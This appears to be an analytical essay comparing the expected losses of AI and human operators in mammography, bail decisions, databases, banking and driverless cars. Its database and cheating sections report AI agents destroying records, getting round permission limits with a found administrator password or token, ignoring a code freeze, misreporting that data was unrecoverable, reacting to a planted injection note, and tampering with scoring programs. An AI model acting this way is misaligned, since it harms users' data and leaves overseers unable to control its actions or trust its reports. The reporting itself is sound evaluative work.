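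Screening also had a higher sensitivity in the AI group, where it found 80.5% of the cancers that came to light by the end of follow-up, against 73.8% in the standard group. Together with the numbers of interval cancers, these percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found by screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives later, but some might never have become dangerous, and treating those harms women without benefit. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell how many of the extra cancers are of each kind.

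The trial could detect missed cancers that surfaced within two years (interval cancers) and false alarms, in which doctors recalled a healthy woman for more tests. It could not show whether fewer women died. False alarms were equally common in both groups, at about 1.5% of women, or roughly ten for every interval cancer. The two methods can therefore be ranked without deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer. The AI method also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, so it could be worth adopting even if it only matched the standard method on harm.

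### Comparing a judge with a risk score

The two kinds of error are harder to ignore in court. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signed promise or require cash bail. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a score calculated from a person's age and criminal history. The judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, usually to be more lenient.

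A judge can err by releasing someone whom the police then arrest for a new crime, or by requiring bail from someone who would not have been arrested. The records show only the first mistake, because nobody can observe what the second person would have done if released. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*.

Random assignment lets researchers compare the judge alone with the judge who sees the score, even though they can't tell which of the people denied release would have stayed out of trouble. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Suppose there are 700 in each group, and the judge releases 540 of them without the score and 560 with it. Then 160 people face unnecessary bail in the first group and 140 in the second. The researchers don't need to know the total, because the difference is 20 whatever the total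 is. In the actual data, showing the judge the score made no significant difference to either kind of mistake.

The score never made decisions alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for that option. Suppose the judge and the score disagreed in 250 of 1,000 cases. The judge released 200 people for whom the score recommended bail, of whom 60 committed new crimes and 140 did not. The judge also required bail from 50 people whom the score would have released. An unknown number of them, u, would have committed new crimes if released.

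Following the score would have prevented 60 wrongful releases and added u. It would also have added 140 unnecessary bails and removed 50 − u. If a wrongful release costs 1 and an unnecessary bail costs c, the extra loss from following the score is

(u − 60) + c × (90 + u)

Since u can be anything from 0 to 50, each value of c gives a range.

| Cost of an unnecessary bail (wrongful release = 1) | Extra loss from the score alone | Better operator |
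|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −55.5 to −3 | Score |
| 0.5 | −15 to +60 | Unclear |
| 1 | +30 to +130 | Judge |

The judge is certainly better when c is above 0.67, and the score is certainly better when c is below about 0.07. All the uncertainty comes from the 50 people whom only the judge would have held to bail. The ranges are therefore narrow when the score is usually harsher than the judge, as in Dane County.

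In the real data, following the score alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail but no clear difference in wrongful releases. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the judge is better if an unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrongful release. Below that ratio the result is unclear, and the score was not clearly better at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100. They describe the algorithm as less accurate than the judge, but the overall comparison is inconclusive if both mistakes count equally.

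The choice therefore depends on the ratio of the cost of an unnecessary bail to that of a wrongful release, which the trial can't determine. If an unnecessary bail costs $3,000 on average in lost wages and time in jail, and a wrongful release costs $1,500, the ratio is 2 and the judge is better. If a wrongful release costs $10,000, the ratio is 0.3 and the trial doesn't show which is better. Individual costs also vary widely around these averages. Some people pay their bail and go home, while others lose their jobs, and a new crime may be a minor theft or an assault.

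Another limit is that the analysis uses interim data from about 40% of the experiment's cases. It also treats bail as the right decision for anyone who would have committed a crime after release, even if bail would not have prevented the crime.

### Human and machine as a third operator

Two operators together can do better than either alone because each may catch what the other misses. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) gives the example of a laboratory worker who notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that notices 70%. If their errors are independent, they both miss only 6% of hazards (20% × 30%). An assistant that looks too unreliable to work alone could therefore cut the number of hazards missed by more than two-thirds, compared with the worker alone.

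If the errors are correlated, the chance that both miss is

pq + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

where p and q are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between misses.

| Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% |
| 0.25 | 10.6% |
| 0.5 | 15.2% |
| 0.76 | 20.0% |

When the correlation between the worker's misses and the assistant's is 0.76, the assistant misses every hazard that the worker misses, so it adds nothing. Radpour argues that the correlation should usually be low, because software doesn't get tired or bored, but warns that it rises when people defer to the AI.

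Both calculations assume that the worker acts on every correct warning and never lets the assistant's silence overrule a correct suspicion. Suppose instead that the worker acts on a fraction a of the warnings about hazards they had missed. When the assistant fails to warn of a hazard that the worker would have caught alone, the worker dismisses it a fraction d of the time. If their initial errors are independent, the pair misses

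0.2 × (1 − 0.7a) + 0.8 × 0.3 × d

With a = 0.5 and d = 0.3, this is 20.2%, slightly worse than the worker alone. The physicians who left out good recommendations in effect had a low a. A low a reduces the benefit of the assistant, but the pair can do worse than the person alone only if d is positive.

False alarms, by contrast, become more common when either the worker or the assistant can stop work. If each independently raises a false alarm in 10% of safe situations, the laboratory will stop unnecessarily in 19% of them. Radpour regards this as mere friction compared with a missed hazard. That may be right when the hazard is an explosion, but when a false alarm leads a court to set unnecessary bail, it harms the person who is held.

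### Nurses and misleading predictions

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment that tests what happens when the AI is wrong. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. Participants did well if they gave high ratings to patients who had an emergency and low ratings to those who didn't. They worked without AI, with an AI-predicted chance of an emergency, with AI notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both.

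When the predictions were most accurate, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. The notes had a similar but weaker effect, and adding them to the predictions made no significant difference. Participants did badly even on cases that people without AI found easy. This is the situation that d describes, in which people abandon a correct judgment because of the AI's output. Further analysis suggested that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones, so telling them to be careful may not have helped.

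The researchers chose cases on which the AI did well, moderately or badly, so the results don't measure how often nurses on a real ward would meet a misleading prediction. Whether the tool does more good than harm depends on that frequency. In a rough calculation where every prediction either improves performance by 60% or worsens it by 108%, from the same starting point, the gains and losses cancel out if about 36% of predictions are misleading. If the losses occur on patients for whom a mistake does five times as much harm, they cancel out at 10%, so an early-warning system that is right nine times out of ten could have no net benefit.

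Nearly all the participants were students. Experienced nurses might resist bad predictions better, although Morey and colleagues note that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI mistake.

Hiding the machine's answer until the person has decided is one way to keep d low. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. A case with a high enough AI score went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI could add cases for discussion, but its result could not reassure a worried radiologist. The drawback is that all the human reading remains, whereas the Swedish method removed almost half of it.

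Similar reasoning applies to pairs of machines. In the tests of medical advice, answers improved by an average of 2.6 percentage points more when a model reviewed another model's work than when it reviewed its own. The choice of final reviewer mattered even more, and a weak reviewer could make the result worse.

### What changes after a trial

Trials are usually too small to measure rare severe harm, and the number of tasks can overstate how much independent evidence they provide. The 1,100 medical tasks come from only 100 cases, and results on variants of the same case were strongly correlated (0.5 to 0.85). They are equivalent to about 115 to 185 independent tasks by the formula used earlier for copies of a model, which is far too few to rule out rare fatal errors.

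People may also behave differently once a system is permanent. The judge in Dane County saw the score in only half of the cases, and so still regularly decided cases without it. A judge who always saw it might come to rely on it more, or learn when to ignore it. The physicians had the GPT-5.4 assistant for only two assigned cases each, and with practice they might accept more of its advice, both good and bad. A hospital that needs 44% less reading time could give radiologists longer for difficult mammograms or employ fewer radiologists, but the trial tested neither.

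By the time a long trial ends, the software it tested may be out of date. The Swedish trial, which used version 1.7 of its AI system, enrolled its first women in April 2021 and reported its main result in January 2026. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. For interval cancers, the share was about the same (44.5%, compared with 45.0% for version 1.7). An update can therefore improve performance on cancers that radiologists already find without helping with the ones they miss.

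Researchers can sometimes test a new model on data from an old trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an openly available language model, the information behind the risk score and asked it to decide the same bail cases. It would have required unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge did. Repeating the test with a current model would cost little. Such a test can show what the model would have recommended, but not how a judge would have responded to the recommendation.

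## Losses from AI in computer systems and banks

A judge can overrule a risk score, but an agent working directly in a company's database acts on its own mistakes. The loss from such a mistake depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, tested agents on the records of a fictional shop. They used six small language models that anyone can download and nine database engines, the programs that store and retrieve the data.

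The researchers ran 9,468 trials. Some tasks were routine, such as marking an order as shipped, but most contained a hazard. In one, the disk was 95% full and the agent had to free space. In another, the agent was asked to remove everything except a list of tables that the shop used, but the list omitted a backup copy of the orders. In a third, the customer records included a note instructing AI assistants to delete all cancelled orders.

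A trial counted as a permanent loss if the agent destroyed or altered protected records without a reason in its task and the engine could not restore them. With default settings, the four main models caused such a loss in 392 of 3,887 trials, or about 10%. The table shows five of the engines.

| Engine, default settings | Records lost at first | Still lost after recovery | Original records still lost |
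|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ClickHouse | 15.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 13.7% | 4.9% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 13.2% | 11.1% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 15.3% | 7.2% |

The last column leaves out trials in which the agent destroyed only the backup copy of the orders. These made up 215 of the 392 losses.

### Recovery as part of severity

The agents destroyed records about as often on Cassandra as on PostgreSQL, but the errors were much less severe on Cassandra because it automatically copies a table before anyone empties or deletes it. These copies undid every loss.

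If r is the chance that a company can recover its data, the average severity of a deletion is

r × cost of restoring the data + (1 − r) × cost of losing it for good

Suppose the invoice company's machine wrongly deletes the payment records in one of every 10,000 jobs. Restoring them from a backup costs $5,000 in staff time and delay, and losing them permanently costs $500,000. The expected loss is $50 a job without a backup and about $1 with a backup that works 99% of the time. To reduce the loss that much without a backup, the machine would have to make a fiftieth as many mistakes. If the backup works only 90% of the time, the expected loss rises to about $5.45 a job, so testing the backup is worthwhile.

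A backup also limits the loss from deletions by human staff, so it may make both the AI system and the staff much safer without changing which has the lower expected loss. It doesn't help with harm that has spread beyond the database, such as leaked customer records or money paid to a fraudster.

Kaya and colleagues tested backups separately, without any AI. A script made the same set of mistakes on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. With no preparation, 68 of 80 mistakes permanently destroyed protected records. None did after the researchers set up the minimum backup that each engine's makers describe.

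This confirms that the instructions work, but companies should expect somewhat worse results. The researchers made each backup just before the mistake, so there was no recent work to lose. The SQLite backup was a plain copy of the file, and restoring last night's copy would erase everything staff had entered since. On MySQL and MariaDB, restoring the backup recovered the data but did not remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created.

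Recovery can also depend on how soon someone notices the deletion. ClickHouse keeps a deleted table for eight minutes by default, and the researchers tried to recover the data within seconds. A company that noticed after the eight minutes had passed would have lost the table. It also can't rely on the agent to report the damage. In at least 20% of the trials with damage, the agent left no usable account of what it had done, mostly because it reached its step limit before writing a report.

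The loss is harder to value in the 215 trials where only the backup disappeared. The shop still had its orders, but losing them later would have been more expensive without a backup. If there is a 1% chance that the invoice company will need a backup before someone replaces it, losing the backup costs 1% × ($500,000 − $5,000) = $4,950 in expectation. Kaya and colleagues advise against keeping a backup where the agent can delete it.

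### Limiting what an agent may do

Restricting permissions can reduce the chance that an attempted mistake succeeds. The researchers repeated the tasks using accounts with only the permissions that the engines' makers recommend for ordinary work. On Valkey, this cut the number of trials with lost original records from 48 to none. Nearly all the losses there had come from commands that wipe a whole database, which the restricted accounts couldn't run. On PostgreSQL, the number was 21 with or without the restrictions. An account used to maintain orders usually needs permission to delete individual rows, and an agent can do a lot of damage with that permission alone.

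Some agents got around the limits. In the disk-space task, when PostgreSQL or MySQL blocked an attempt to empty or delete a table, the agent sometimes deleted rows from it instead. The researchers also hid an administrator's password in the data. Agents with restricted accounts came across it in 106 trials and used it in 24, usually to make a change that the task required but their own account did not allow. Two of these trials ended in permanent loss.

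### Which model, which engine and which task

The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of engine. With default settings, permanent loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% of trials across the four main models, and from 0% to 15.5% across the nine engines. The task mattered more than either. The agents lost data in 49% of trials when they had to remove unlisted tables and in 35% when they had to free disk space. These two of the twelve tasks accounted for more than two-thirds of the losses. The four routine tasks led to only two losses in 1,296 trials, and a fault in the test equipment probably caused one of them.

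A company therefore can't use the overall 10% loss rate as a forecast. The agents lost data in about 15% of the hazardous tasks. If such tasks made up 1% of the company's work and the rest was routine, the same agents would lose data in about 0.3% of all tasks.

More competent models did not lose less data. Gemma-4-12B had the highest loss rate, although it was among the best at routine tasks. Granite-4.1-8B had the lowest loss rate and was the worst of the four main models at routine tasks on the five engines that all of them could use reasonably well. On OpenSearch, the two models that handled routine tasks well lost data in 27% of hazardous trials, while the two that handled them badly lost data in 6%. Competence may not be the cause of these differences, because there were few models and they also differed in other ways.

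The models also lost data on systems they were bad at using. None of the main models could do half of the routine tasks on Kafka or Valkey, but they lost data in 17% of the hazardous tasks on Kafka and 19% on Valkey, compared with 20% on PostgreSQL. A one-word command can wipe a Valkey database, and it is easier to get right than the precise command needed to find one customer's order.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

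Kaya and colleagues registered seven hypotheses in advance, and four failed. They expected the same mistake to have different permanent effects on the four engines in the scripted test, but only one of 21 mistakes did. They expected the agents' reports to omit or misstate the damage in clearly more than a quarter of cases, but the measured share was 23%. They also expected the planted note to work equally well on every engine, but it didn't, mainly because the agents often never managed to read the note on engines they couldn't use. The fourth test asked whether agents would use the hidden password in a task designed to tempt them, but it was uninformative because no agent in that task found the password.

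Two of the three hypotheses that succeeded, those about permissions and backups, did so largely because of how the researchers set up the tests. The third was that attempts to do damage would vary more between engines than between models. It held on the original measure, which also counted deletions that the tasks had asked for. The result was inconclusive for permanent loss, and for hazardous tasks once the researchers corrected the measure to include updates it had missed.

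The trials also provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials would. Each engine had only 36 versions of the tasks, and repeating a version with the same model nearly always gave the same result. Allowing for this, the true loss rate on MySQL, measured at 15.3%, could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 25%. MySQL might also do better in practice, because it normally keeps a log of changes that can help rebuild lost data, and the researchers cleared this log before each trial. Cassandra's perfect result comes from a recovery test the researchers added after seeing the first results.

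The experiment's main limitation for estimating expected loss is that it counted losses without measuring their size. Destroying one protected record counted the same as destroying all of them. The models were also far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which might recognise more of the hazards.

### Three deleted databases

Kaya and colleagues summarise three cases in which AI agents deleted real databases. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of an application that the founder of SaaStr was building, although he had declared a freeze on changes. The agent told him that it could not restore the data, but Replit's rollback feature restored it.

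In February 2026, an AI agent was moving DataTalks.Club's systems to a new setup. It ran a command to remove infrastructure, using an outdated record of what existed, and deleted the live database and its automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the database, recovered the data a day later from an internal copy.

In April 2026, an AI agent at PocketOS was working on a test system when its login details failed. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used the token to delete the storage that held both the live database and its backups. The hosting provider restored the data from its own backups and later changed its system to delay deletions.

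In each case the data survived because someone kept a copy that the agent could not reach. The companies still suffered disruption, and a customer who had believed Replit's agent might have given up on recoverable data. The experiment does not reproduce these failures well. None of its agents changed anything during a declared freeze, but they had little reason to, because their task was only to count some orders.

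Like Knight Capital's loss, these incidents don't yield an error probability without a count of the jobs that went well. The same is true of *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which catalogues 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. If agents had done 100 million tasks, the rate would be about one in 2.3 million if the catalogue were complete, but about one in 2,300 if it included only one in every thousand cases. The catalogue also excludes honest mistakes, which may well be more common.

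Publicity also skews which losses become known. A deletion by an AI agent makes the news, while a similar mistake by an employee may never become public. Companies that lost their data permanently may be less willing to describe what happened than those that recovered it.

Human administrators delete the wrong data too, but neither the experiment nor these incidents show how often. Kaya and colleagues tested no people, so we can't use their results to judge whether an agent is riskier than the person it would replace. A fair comparison would require giving experienced administrators the same tasks, permissions and backups, and counting their losses in the same way. A company could also make a rough human benchmark from its own records by dividing the number of times it had to restore data after a staff mistake by the number of changes staff made.

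### Cheating rates without severity

Other tests have a known number of runs but no measure of harm. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

*Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%.

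These rates are enough to calculate break-even severity ratios. Astra's cheating would have to be about 79 times as harmful as Gemini 3.8 Flash's to cancel out its lower rate, which seems unlikely. But Fable's would only have to be about twice as harmful as Neon's, and the published rates don't show whether it is.

The harm from one act of cheating can vary a lot. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. The loss was trivial if the other team could recreate the file in ten minutes, but it might have cost thousands of dollars if that took them a week.

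Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that frequent cheating on small tasks may still be a warning about larger ones. Anthropic research mentioned by InternetUA gives this view some support, because models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. The cheating rate could therefore help predict severe harm, but a company would still need to estimate how likely that harm is and what it would cost.

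### AI investment and losses at banks

Bank records, unlike the agent tests, measure losses in dollars. Large American banks report their *operational losses* to the Federal Reserve. These are losses from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events such as fraud. In *AI and Operational Losses*, McLemore and Mihov (2025) studied 259,408 of these losses, each of at least $20,000, at 36 banks from 2010 to 2018. The average bank had about 252 such losses a quarter, totaling $181 million.

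The researchers measured a bank's investment in AI by the share of its employees who had AI skills, judging by the job titles, job descriptions, patents and publications in their online CVs. A bank's share of AI specialists may not match how much work its AI systems did.

Banks with a larger share of AI staff had larger losses. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, roughly the typical difference between banks, was associated with 24% higher losses relative to the bank's assets. For the median bank, with $174 billion in assets, this increase comes to about $12 million a quarter.

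Both the frequency and the size of losses were higher. Converting the study's estimates into percentages, the same increase in AI staff went with about 17% more loss events and a 13% higher average loss per event. Multiplying the two gives

1.17 × 1.13 ≈ 1.32

or about 32% more dollars lost. This is close to the 30% that the study's direct estimate for total dollars implies. It differs from the 24% because that figure measures losses relative to assets.

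The largest 1% of loss events, measured against the size of the bank, accounted for about 82% of average losses relative to assets and about 84% of the increase associated with AI. A bank that tracked only the cost and frequency of its routine errors would therefore miss most of this increase.

The increase came mainly from fraud by outsiders, failures in dealing with clients, and system breakdowns. The estimate for failed transactions and processing errors, the category closest to an invoice clerk's work, was positive but not statistically significant. The study therefore provides little evidence that AI systems make more processing errors than clerks.

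### Whether AI caused the losses

Banks with more AI staff may differ in other ways that raise their losses, such as offering more complicated products. When McLemore and Mihov compared each bank with itself over time, the estimated effect of AI fell by about a third but remained significant.

They also used a method based on where banks had recruited in the past. Some banks already employed many science and engineering graduates from universities that were strong in AI research, and could later hire AI specialists more easily. If these connections affect losses only through AI, the extra losses at such banks must be due to AI. The estimated increase in losses was about twice as large as in the simple comparison.

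However, the same connections might also have helped a bank build up electronic trading or online banking, which carry their own risks. The researchers adjusted for links to universities strong in other areas of computer science, for local labour markets and for earlier losses, and the effect remained. These checks make a causal effect more plausible but can't rule out every difference between banks.

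The timing also fits a causal effect, though less clearly than McLemore and Mihov suggest. Losses rose about a year after a bank increased its AI staff, and the rise seemed temporary, perhaps because the bank was still learning to use the new systems. They conclude that this timing rules out the reverse explanation, in which losses lead banks to invest in AI. But losses also tended to be higher in the year before an increase. That estimate was about half as large as the later one and not statistically significant, but with only 36 banks, some of the rise may have come first.

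Good risk management seems to reduce the extra losses associated with AI staff. Among the 17 banks with data on the quality of their risk management, these losses were smaller or absent where risk management was strong.

The study compares banks with one another, so even if AI did cause the losses, it doesn't show whether a machine loses more than the person it replaced. Its results adjust for a bank's assets but not for the number of transactions, so some of the extra losses may come from handling more transactions. It also leaves out benefits elsewhere. McLemore and Mihov cite research that found fewer bad loans at banks that adopted AI. The study's data end in 2018, before banks could use agents built on language models. A direct comparison would need losses per million transactions of the same kind, recorded separately for staff and software.

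## What people and laws require besides a lower expected loss

If a bank kept separate loss records for staff and software, and the software lost less per million transactions, the bank would have a strong reason to use the software. But customers, regulators and courts might still object because of who bears the losses, or because they think the bank did not take reasonable care to prevent them.

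### The case for the lower expected loss

Any rule that sometimes picks the operator with the higher expected loss leads to more harm on average. Suppose a country has 100 road deaths a year with human drivers and would have 70 with machines. Keeping the human drivers means 30 more deaths a year, whatever the reason for keeping them. If everyone faces the same risk, each person also has a better chance of surviving the year with the machines.

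RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) applies this reasoning to when driverless cars go on sale. It summarises a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. In one scenario, driverless cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in the US in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Kalra and Groves examined 500 possible futures, and early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all of them.

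The cars' initial safety matters little to this result, because few people own them at first. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If driverless cars did 1% of the driving and were 10% safer, they would save about 37 lives a year, and if they were 10% more dangerous, they would cause about 37 more deaths. Most of the 1.1 million lives saved come decades later. The same reasoning could justify selling cars that are worse than human drivers, as long as early sales made them improve faster. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) object that this puts today's road users at extra risk in the hope of later benefits.

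The model also assumes that the cars improve mainly by driving many miles, so delaying their sale slows their progress. Waymo's record gives some reason to doubt this, since a few thousand taxis had injury-crash rates far below the human rate before anyone could buy such a car. If small fleets are enough to improve the cars, a strict standard for selling them might delay them by much less than 20 years.

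Kalra thought the best time to launch driverless cars was probably somewhere between the two scenarios, because one crash could provoke a backlash that halts the industry. By RAND's figures, an early launch would still save more lives on average than waiting, unless the chance of a backlash was above 47%. This assumes that a backlash would mean driverless cars never saved any lives, and that waiting carried no risk of one.

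Choosing the lowest expected loss also requires considering all the options. Koopman and Widen describe a car that is safer than the average car because it has automatic emergency braking, but more dangerous when it drives itself than when a person drives it. If ordinary cars cause 100 deaths, and cars with emergency braking cause 80 when people drive them and 90 when they drive themselves, then self-driving is safer than the average car but isn't the best choice. They cite one analysis in which early users of an automated driving feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off.

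### Who bears the harm

Koopman and Widen accept that a machine should reduce total harm but think this is not enough. In one of their hypothetical cases, road deaths fall by half, but everyone harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote the researcher Goodall, who doubts that people would accept a car that killed 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians.

Goodall's car saves 900 lives. The objection to it makes more sense as a limit on how much risk we may impose on one group to benefit another than as a claim that some deaths should be weighted more heavily. Rejecting the car by weighting deaths differently would require counting a pedestrian's death as more than ten times as bad as an occupant's, and few people would defend that weight.

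This objection is weaker the more the groups overlap. If everyone drove and walked equally often, each person's chance of dying would fall, and each would have reason to accept the change. But someone who never travels by car gets only the added risk. Unlike passengers, who can refuse to ride, pedestrians never agreed to share the road with the machine. They never agreed to share it with human drivers either, though, so their lack of consent counts against the machine mainly where the machine increases their risk.

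A regulator may not have to choose between the groups. If all the deaths involve school buses, engineers know which fault to look for, and the regulator can demand a repair while keeping the benefit elsewhere.

Loss of accountability is a separate worry. A court can punish a drunk driver who kills someone, but a fatal software error may be the work of hundreds of engineers, none of whom acted recklessly. Koopman and Widen would judge a computer driver's conduct by the same standards as a person's and hold the manufacturer responsible. A good overall record would be no defence, just as saving 1,000 lives does not entitle a surgeon to kill someone. Their approach would give victims someone to sue without keeping human drivers in place of safer computer drivers. But damages that a company can easily afford might deter carelessness less than prison does.

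### Penalising large accidents

Safety engineers often plot the risk of a chemical plant or dam as a *frequency and consequence curve*, or F–N curve. This is Kaplan and Garrick's curve with damage measured in deaths, so it shows how often accidents kill at least N people. Regulators can draw a limit on the same graph and require the facility's curve to stay below it.

The shape of the limit determines how heavily it penalises large accidents. A well-known Dutch guideline for hazardous plants sets the highest acceptable frequency per year at

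0.001 / N²

Accidents that kill at least 10 people are allowed at most once in 100,000 years, and those that kill at least 100 at most once in 10 million years. Accidents that kill ten times as many people must be 100 times as rare because the formula divides by N², where N is the number of deaths. If it divided by N, they would have to be only ten times as rare, and the limit would be no stricter per death for large accidents than for small ones.

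Suppose a plant's human operators would cause an accident that kills 10 people once in 125,000 years, while an automated system would cause one that kills 100 people once in 2 million years. The expected number of deaths per 100,000 years is 8 with the human operators and 5 with the automated system. The human operators meet the Dutch guideline, but the automated system's accident is five times as frequent as the guideline allows.

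The penalty can also be a weight in the expected loss. Suppose that in the country with 100 road deaths a year, human drivers kill people one at a time. The machines kill 50 people a year one at a time, and once every ten years a shared failure kills 200 at once.

| How an accident with N deaths counts | Human drivers, per year | Machines, per year |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100 | 70 |
| N^1.5 | 100 | 333 |
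| N² | 100 | 4,050 |

The ranking reverses once the exponent is above about 1.17. At that point, each death in the large accident counts as much as 2.5 separate deaths.

An obvious objection to the penalty is that it increases total deaths. A government that keeps the human drivers avoids one 200-death accident per decade but accepts 300 more deaths overall. The lack of news coverage doesn't reduce the suffering of families whose relatives die one at a time.

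Large accidents can do extra damage, as when many stalled cars block the roads at once, but an analyst can add that damage to the severity directly. With the figures in the table, the human drivers are the better choice only if each large accident does further harm as bad as 300 deaths. An estimate of further harm is easier to debate than an exponent, because people can look for evidence of the harm.

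Uncertainty about how often the shared failure happens is another reason for caution. If it happened every four years instead of every ten, the machines would cause 100 deaths a year and lose their whole advantage, and a government with only a few years of data couldn't tell which rate was right. A disaster from which a society could never recover is also a special case because, like the small shop that goes bankrupt on its first bad day, the society would have no later years to average out the loss.

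### How safe people say a machine must be

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people in China how acceptable they found a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. Some rated the risks for ordinary traffic, and others rated the same risks for a future with self-driving cars. Half of each group accepted a yearly risk of 2.1 deaths per million people from human drivers but only 0.5 from self-driving cars, respectively. Averaged over several levels of acceptance, the results implied that self-driving cars should be four to five times as safe as human drivers, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths.

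*Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, by Liu, Wang and Vincent, reports similar results from the same method for 549 people in South Korea. On average, they required self-driving cars to be 5.5 times as safe as human drivers for deaths and 4.0 times as safe for injuries, compared with 4.7 and 2.4 in China. Waymo reports that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which makes them about 5.6 times as safe on that measure and would meet both groups' average requirements for injuries.

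The answers are a poor guide to the total risk that people tolerate in practice. China's road death rate was about 90 times the rate that half the Chinese respondents accepted for human drivers, and South Korea's was about eight times the rate that half the Korean respondents accepted. Yet people in both countries use the roads every day. Insurance Journal (2018) reports that, in the original survey, self-driving cars would have to be 100 times as safe as current traffic to be "broadly acceptable". That demand probably reflects dislike of traffic deaths in general as well as distrust of machines.

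In the first survey of *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 1,745 Americans how much safer than the average driver a self-driving taxi, or a human taxi driver, would have to be for them to accept a ride. Only 11% would accept a self-driving car that was 10% safer. The median respondent said that 66% of accidents would be eliminated if everyone drove as they did. People who thought they drove more safely required self-driving cars to be safer.

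Some of this confidence may be justified. A few dangerous drivers raise the average risk, so most people can be safer than average. In the American truck study, nearly half the safety-critical events would not have happened if every driver had matched the safer group. But in a second survey, Shariff and colleagues asked 896 people to rank themselves against other drivers instead, and the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers. Only half of all drivers can be safer than the median driver, so many of these people must have been wrong.

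A third study, with 1,925 online participants, tested whether correcting people's overconfidence in their own driving would change how much safety they demand. On average, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68%. The researchers told half of them that people tend to overrate themselves. Those participants lowered their own rank from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st and demanded less of human drivers, but their demands of self-driving cars didn't fall significantly. Overconfidence may therefore not be why people demand more of machines.

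More recent British research suggests that the wording of a standard also matters. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises six workshops in which people moderately supported requiring a self-driving car to match a "careful and competent" human driver. Support grew when they understood that this meant better than average. They described this driver mostly by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and seldom by crash statistics.

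Shariff and colleagues warn that people may behave quite differently once they can use the cars. Waymo's record number of rides in California in 2026 doesn't contradict the surveys, because its cars crash far less often than the 10%-safer car that most Americans rejected, and its passengers chose to ride. Pedestrians and other drivers have no comparable way to show whether they accept the risk.

### Careful driving and lower total harm

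Laws can set a competence standard, which requires a machine to drive like a careful and competent person, or a risk standard, which requires total harm to fall. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 includes both, aiming for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and for roads to be safer with them than without them. The UK government expects meeting the first aim to achieve the second.

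The competence standard and the risk standard can give different results. Suppose people in a city drive 100 million miles a year and have 100 injury crashes, or one per million miles, while careful drivers have only 0.7 per million. A machine with 0.6 crashes per million miles passes the competence standard. But if its rides are so cheap that it replaces all human driving and total mileage rises to 180 million, there will be 108 crashes a year, and it fails the risk standard. A machine with 0.8 crashes per million miles that replaces all human driving without adding miles would cut crashes to 80, so it passes the risk standard even though it is worse than a careful driver.

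A machine can also reduce harm while behaving in ways that would be unacceptable in a person. In another hypothetical case from Koopman and Widen, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign.

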